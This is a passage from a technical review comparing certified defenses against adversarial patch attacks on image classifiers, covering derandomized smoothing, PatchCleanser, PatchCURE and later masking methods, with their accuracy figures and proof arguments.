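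ViP offers a cleaner test, because Li and colleagues copied Salman and colleagues' fine-tuning settings and changed little besides the starting weights. Their weights came from a masked autoencoder, a transformer trained without labels to reconstruct hidden squares of an image, so the network had already learned from incomplete images before it was fine-tuned on strips. Certified accuracy rose by about two points at every strip width, and doubling the fine-tuning to 60 epochs added another point, for 41.4% with 19-pixel strips. Training on incomplete images may not explain the whole gain, because the masked autoencoder weights also give a better classifier of complete images, with 83.7% accuracy against 81.9% for the DeiT weights.

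Xiang's *patch defense leaderboard*, a public table of results, overstates the certified accuracy of ViP's ViT-B with a stride of 10. It lists 49.8%, while the paper by Li and colleagues gives 39.8%. Both give the same clean accuracy of 69.9%. The leaderboard is sorted by certified accuracy and has this entry between 40.6% and 38.3%, so the first digit of 49.8% is a misprint.

ViP reached its highest certified accuracy with a larger network, ViT-L. With 19-pixel strips and a stride of 5, ViT-L certified 45.4% of images and classified 74.1% correctly, compared with 39.6% and 70.1% for ViT-B under the same conditions. The larger network raised certified accuracy by 5.8 percentage points, nearly three times the gain from the new pretraining.

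## What did PatchCleanser gain by replacing votes with masks, and what did it give up?

Derandomized smoothing outvotes a patch, whereas *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) masks it. PatchCleanser competes with Levine and Feizi's method rather than extending it. Its proof doesn't use a vote margin, and its experiments use derandomized smoothing as one of the baselines.

A vote is safe only if most copies of the image miss the patch, so each copy can show very little of the image. PatchCleanser needs only one copy without the patch, so every copy can show almost the whole image. Against a patch covering 2% of an ImageNet image, it reached 62.1% certified accuracy and 83.9% clean accuracy, compared with 38.3% certified and 69.3% clean for Salman and colleagues' earlier smoothed ViT-B.

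### How two rounds of masking find the right label

PatchCleanser hides one square of the image at a time. Its 36 square masks form a 6×6 grid and overlap enough that any allowed patch lies completely under at least one. Each mask must therefore be as wide as the patch plus the distance between the left edges of neighboring masks, minus one pixel. A 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image requires masks 64 pixels wide, with left edges up to 33 pixels apart.

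In the first round, the classifier labels the image once under each of the 36 masks. If all the labels are the same, PatchCleanser returns that label. If not, it takes each mask whose label differs from the most common one, keeps that mask in place and adds each of the 36 masks as a second one. If all 36 resulting labels are the same for any of these masks, PatchCleanser returns that label. Otherwise, it returns the most common label from the first round.

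The certificate requires the classifier to label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself. Suppose an attacker then adds a patch, and let C be a mask that covers it. With C in place, the attacked image is identical to the clean one, so every prediction that involves C is correct. This rules out a wrong answer at each of the three exits:

- The first round cannot agree on a wrong label, because C gives the correct one.
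- A dissenting mask with a wrong label cannot pass the second round, because adding C brings back the correct label and breaks the agreement.
- If the most common label is wrong, C is itself a dissenter. All its second-round labels are correct, so PatchCleanser returns the correct label before it can fall back on the most common one.

With 36 masks, PatchCleanser has to check 666 masked copies of an image to certify it, 36 with a single mask and 630 with a pair. If any copy is labeled wrongly, the image can't be certified. The smoothed ViT-B, by contrast, can certify an image even when 61 of its 224 strips vote for the wrong class.

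### Why seeing most of the image helps

PatchCleanser can require unanimity because its masked images are much easier to classify than strips. Two 64-pixel masks hide at most 16% of the image, while a 19-pixel strip shows only 8.5% of it. The classifier can also be any ordinary network, with no limit on its receptive field.

A small part of the gain came from a better starting network. Without a defense, PatchCleanser's ViT-B classifies 84.8% of images correctly, compared with 81.8% for the one Salman and colleagues used. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy is still higher as a share of its network's undefended accuracy, at 73% compared with 47% for the smoothed ViT-B.

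Training on masked images matters more for convolutional networks than for vision transformers. Xiang's public leaderboard lists 41.6% certified accuracy for PatchCleanser with an ordinary ResNet-50 and 53.0% with one trained this way. For ViT-B, the same kind of training raised certified accuracy only from 61.6% to 62.1%. Even without it, PatchCleanser's ResNet-50 did much better than the 18.3% that Salman and colleagues obtained from column smoothing with a ResNet-50 and 19-pixel strips. However, PatchCleanser's ResNet-50 started from stronger weights.

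PatchCleanser's highest certified accuracy on the leaderboard, 64.9%, comes from training with Greedy Cutout, a more elaborate way of hiding regions of the image. That is 2.8 points higher than the original, but clean accuracy fell 1.5 points to 82.4%.

Masks do more harm when one small region identifies the object. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) show this on German road signs in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, with a patch covering 2.4% of the image. With their small, normally trained network, a mask at the border caused errors on about 3% of signs, but each of the four central masks caused errors on 50% to 59%. Once a mask hides the digits, speed limits of 30, 50 and 80 look the same. PatchCleanser certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test.

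They then trained the network on images partly covered by random pairs of PatchCleanser's masks, choosing central masks more often. The masks, the prediction procedure and the proof stayed the same.

| Network | Certified, normal training | Certified, mask-aware training | Clean accuracy with the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 1.7% | 53.5% | 93.8% → 93.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.8% | 60.0% | 96.1% → 93.7% |

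These figures come from 2,000 test images and one training run per setting. The baseline networks were trained on images without hidden regions, whereas the original PatchCleanser used Cutout, which hides random squares. The experiment therefore shows that training with hidden regions is essential for traffic signs, but it doesn't measure how much better it is to train with the defense's own masks than with random squares.

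### The patch limit

PatchCleanser's main sacrifice is that the defender must choose a maximum patch size before making any prediction. With 64-pixel masks spaced 33 pixels apart, a 33-pixel patch can start one pixel before the second mask and end one pixel beyond the first. Neither mask fully covers it, so the proof fails for every image. Salman and colleagues had pointed out the same weakness in PatchGuard, whose models each have 0% certified accuracy against patches larger than their mask.

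Derandomized smoothing needs no such limit, since the defender can check the same votes against any patch size. An image with a lead of 150 votes with 19-pixel strips is safe against any square patch up to 56 pixels wide. An image with a smaller lead is still safe against smaller patches.

The leaderboard therefore notes separate records for known and unknown patch sizes. The table compares the leading results for the 2% ImageNet patch.

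| Defense | Network | Patch limit fixed in advance? | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECViT | ViT-B | no | 78.6% | 41.7% |
| ViP | ViT-L | no | 74.1% | 45.4% |
| PatchCleanser | ViT-B | yes | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| PatchCleanser with Greedy Cutout | ViT-B | yes | 82.4% | 64.9% |

The defender needs to know only an upper limit on the patch's size, not the exact size. With the limit set at 64×64 pixels, four times the area of the 2% patch, PatchCleanser still certified 46.1% of images. That guarantee also covers every smaller square, so even with this limit PatchCleanser matches the best smoothing result against the 2% patch. It certified 20.5% of images against patches of 112×112 pixels, a quarter of the image. Column smoothing with 19-pixel strips cannot certify any image against a patch wider than 93 pixels, because the required lead in votes exceeds the number of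 strips.

Masks can also handle patches with unusual shapes if the defender plans for them. Xiang and colleagues found six rectangles such that any rectangular patch of up to 1% of the image, from a long horizontal strip to a long vertical one, fits inside at least one of them. With masks for all six, PatchCleanser certified 49.8% of 500 ImageNet images, compared with 68.2% with masks for square patches only. Column smoothing fails completely against the widest of these shapes.

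To defend against two separate patches, PatchCleanser uses pairs of masks in the first round instead of single masks, and certification requires checking combinations of four masks. It certified 45.8% of images against two square patches that each cover 1% of the image, compared with 63.2% against a single square patch covering 2%.

### The cost of repeated passes, and PatchCURE

PatchCleanser needs 36 passes through the network on a clean image where all the first-round labels agree. If they disagree, it may need up to 666. Xiang and colleagues measured an average of 672 milliseconds per ImageNet image, compared with 4,740 milliseconds for the original column smoothing and 44 for PatchGuard.

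PatchCleanser's speed advantage over column smoothing disappears once a transformer replaces column smoothing's original network. Salman and colleagues' smoothed ViT-B took 33 times as long as an undefended ViT-B when it used every strip, and 3.4 times as long when it used every tenth strip. PatchCleanser needs at least 36 full passes per image.

Using fewer masks makes PatchCleanser faster, but each mask must be larger. With four masks, each 128 pixels wide, its running time fell to 79 milliseconds and its certified accuracy to 44.3%. Even though a diagonal pair of these masks hides 63% of the image, the network still classifies 44.3% of images correctly under every pair.

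*PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reduces PatchCleanser's computation by combining its masks with the small receptive fields of PatchGuard. It splits the network into two parts. The first runs once and produces a grid of features, each of which depends on only a small area of the image. PatchCURE then applies PatchCleanser's two rounds of masking to this grid instead of the pixels, so only the second part has to run repeatedly.

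In one version, each token in the first nine of ViT-B's twelve attention layers attends only to tokens in the same column of the 14×14 grid. Each token therefore depends on a strip 16 pixels wide, and a 32-pixel patch can corrupt at most three of the 14 columns. The strips resemble those of column smoothing, but the network processes them all in one pass. Its last three layers then combine the unmasked strips, whereas a vote never combines evidence from different strips in this way.

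The position of the split controls the trade-off. Splitting before the first layer gives PatchCleanser itself, while splitting after the last leaves only an averaging step and a linear classifier to repeat, which adds almost nothing to the running time. Xiang and colleagues report that their fastest versions run at about the speed of an undefended ViT-B and certify at least 18 points more than earlier fast defenses. The best of those, PatchGuard, certified 26.0%, so the fastest PatchCURE models certify at least 44%. That exceeds ECViT's 41.7% with far less computation, but PatchCURE still needs a limit on patch size.

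### Recovering the label or only detecting an attack

PatchCleanser and derandomized smoothing both recover the correct label of an attacked image, whereas a detection defense may raise an alarm instead. Detection is easier to certify because one round of masks is enough. If the classifier labels the clean image correctly under each mask applied alone, then on an attacked image the mask that covers the patch restores the correct label. Any wrong prediction disagrees with that label, which triggers the alarm.

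Xiang and colleagues used PatchCleanser's masks to certify detection for 74.3% of ImageNet images, 12 percentage points more than for recovery. However, an attacker can make a detection defense raise the alarm every time, which is a serious problem for a car with no driver to take over.

A detection score also means little without the false alarm rate, since a detector that always raises an alarm catches every attack. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the trade-off between detection and false alarms. Its defense, HiCert, also raises an alarm when the network has low confidence in its label for any masked copy. HiCert can therefore certify an image even if the network mislabels some masked copies, provided its confidence in those labels is low.

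Against patches covering 2% of an ImageNet image, HiCert raised certified accuracy from 69.3% to 82.0%, but the false alarm rate on correctly classified clean images rose from 16.0% to 48.6%. As a result, the share of clean images that the system classified correctly without an alarm fell from 69.3% to 42.4%.

*CrossCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2024) offers a stronger guarantee, that an attacked image gets the right label without raising an alarm. It runs two recovery defenses and compares their predictions, and can guarantee this for up to 44.7% of ImageNet images.

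### Can one round of masks recover the label?

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 75.5% certified accuracy for recovery against the 2% patch on ImageNet and 84.5% clean accuracy, using only one round of masks. Its masks are smaller, 48 pixels wide, and placed so that six of them cover each possible patch position. When the predictions disagree, CertMask returns a class with exactly six votes if there is one, and otherwise the class with the most votes.

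Their theorems establish how many masks this sixfold coverage requires, but they do not show that the voting rule returns the right label, and in the worst case it returns a wrong one. The six masks that cover the patch give the correct label, but the attacker may be able to influence all the other predictions. If one of those also gives the correct label and the rest agree on a wrong one, the correct class has seven votes. No class then has exactly six votes, so the wrong class wins by majority.

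Suppose the classifier predicts "dog" when masks cover the top-left corner and "cat" when they cover the bottom-right corner. The image could be a dog with a patch at the top left or a cat with a patch at the bottom right. Single masks may produce the same labels in both cases, so changing the rule for choosing among those labels would not solve the problem. PatchCleanser uses a second round of masking to resolve this ambiguity.

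The 75.5% is close to PatchCleanser's 74.3% for detection, which also depends on single masks. Without a proof of the voting rule, it should not count as an improvement on the 62.1% for recovery. Another result supports this. Against the 3% patch, using every mask six times in the same position gave the same clean and certified accuracy as using it once, 82.0% and 78.6%, because the copies add no information.

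CertMask's claimed saving in computation is also doubtful. Lyu and colleagues emphasise that its computation grows in proportion to the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's can grow with the square of that number. But their formula gives CertMask 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks for the 2% patch, while PatchCleanser needs 36 passes when its first-round labels agree and at most 666 otherwise.

Derandomized smoothing is only a baseline in *CertMask*, and Saxena and colleagues simply cite it as earlier work.

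### Certifying an image that may already contain a patch

The usual certificates start from a clean test image and cover every patch an attacker might add. But a deployed system receives an image that may already have been attacked, and its operator wants to know whether to trust the prediction.

Derandomized smoothing can provide this guarantee. If the top class leads by enough votes on the received image, no patch-sized change can alter the answer. Restoring the original image is one such change, so the answer must be the one the defended model would have given without the patch. But the attack may already have reduced the lead, so guaranteeing a certificate for every attacked version requires about twice the usual lead on the clean image. For a 32-pixel patch and 19-pixel strips, that is a lead of more than 200 votes out of 224.

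*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that existing masking defenses cannot do the same. Without the true label, these defenses have to compare the masked predictions with the network's prediction on the received image. If a patch has changed that prediction, the mask that covers the patch restores the original label, so the predictions disagree and certification fails.

MRCert solves this by checking combinations of up to four masks. The table gives their ImageNet results for a 32-pixel patch. The last column is the share of images for which the defense also guarantees a certificate on every attacked version.

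| Defense | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Certified after an attack too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing baseline | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% | impossible |
| MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

MRCert keeps masking's high clean accuracy and slightly exceeds smoothing in the last column, but its ordinary certified accuracy is 14 points below PatchCURE's. Zhou and colleagues use a smoothing defense as a baseline and create patched test images with Levine and Feizi's attack procedure. MRCert certified the correct label for 24.8% of the images on which a 32-pixel patch fooled the undefended network, while PatchCURE did so for none.

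Filtered-ViT (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025) uses Levine and Feizi's method as a component, placing a filter in front of a smoothed vision transformer. The filter suppresses patches by replacing each pixel with a weighted median of its neighbours before the image is divided into strips. Under one particular attack, which placed four 1% patches in the corners, Filtered-ViT classified 46.3% of ImageNet images correctly. This figure is not certified accuracy.

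The original certificate does not apply unchanged, because the filter spreads the patch's influence. The filter's largest window is 7×7 pixels, so a patch can affect pixels up to three away from its edges. If the filter also uses an attention map computed from the whole image, a patch could affect every strip, and counting the strips it overlaps would no longer give a valid certificate.
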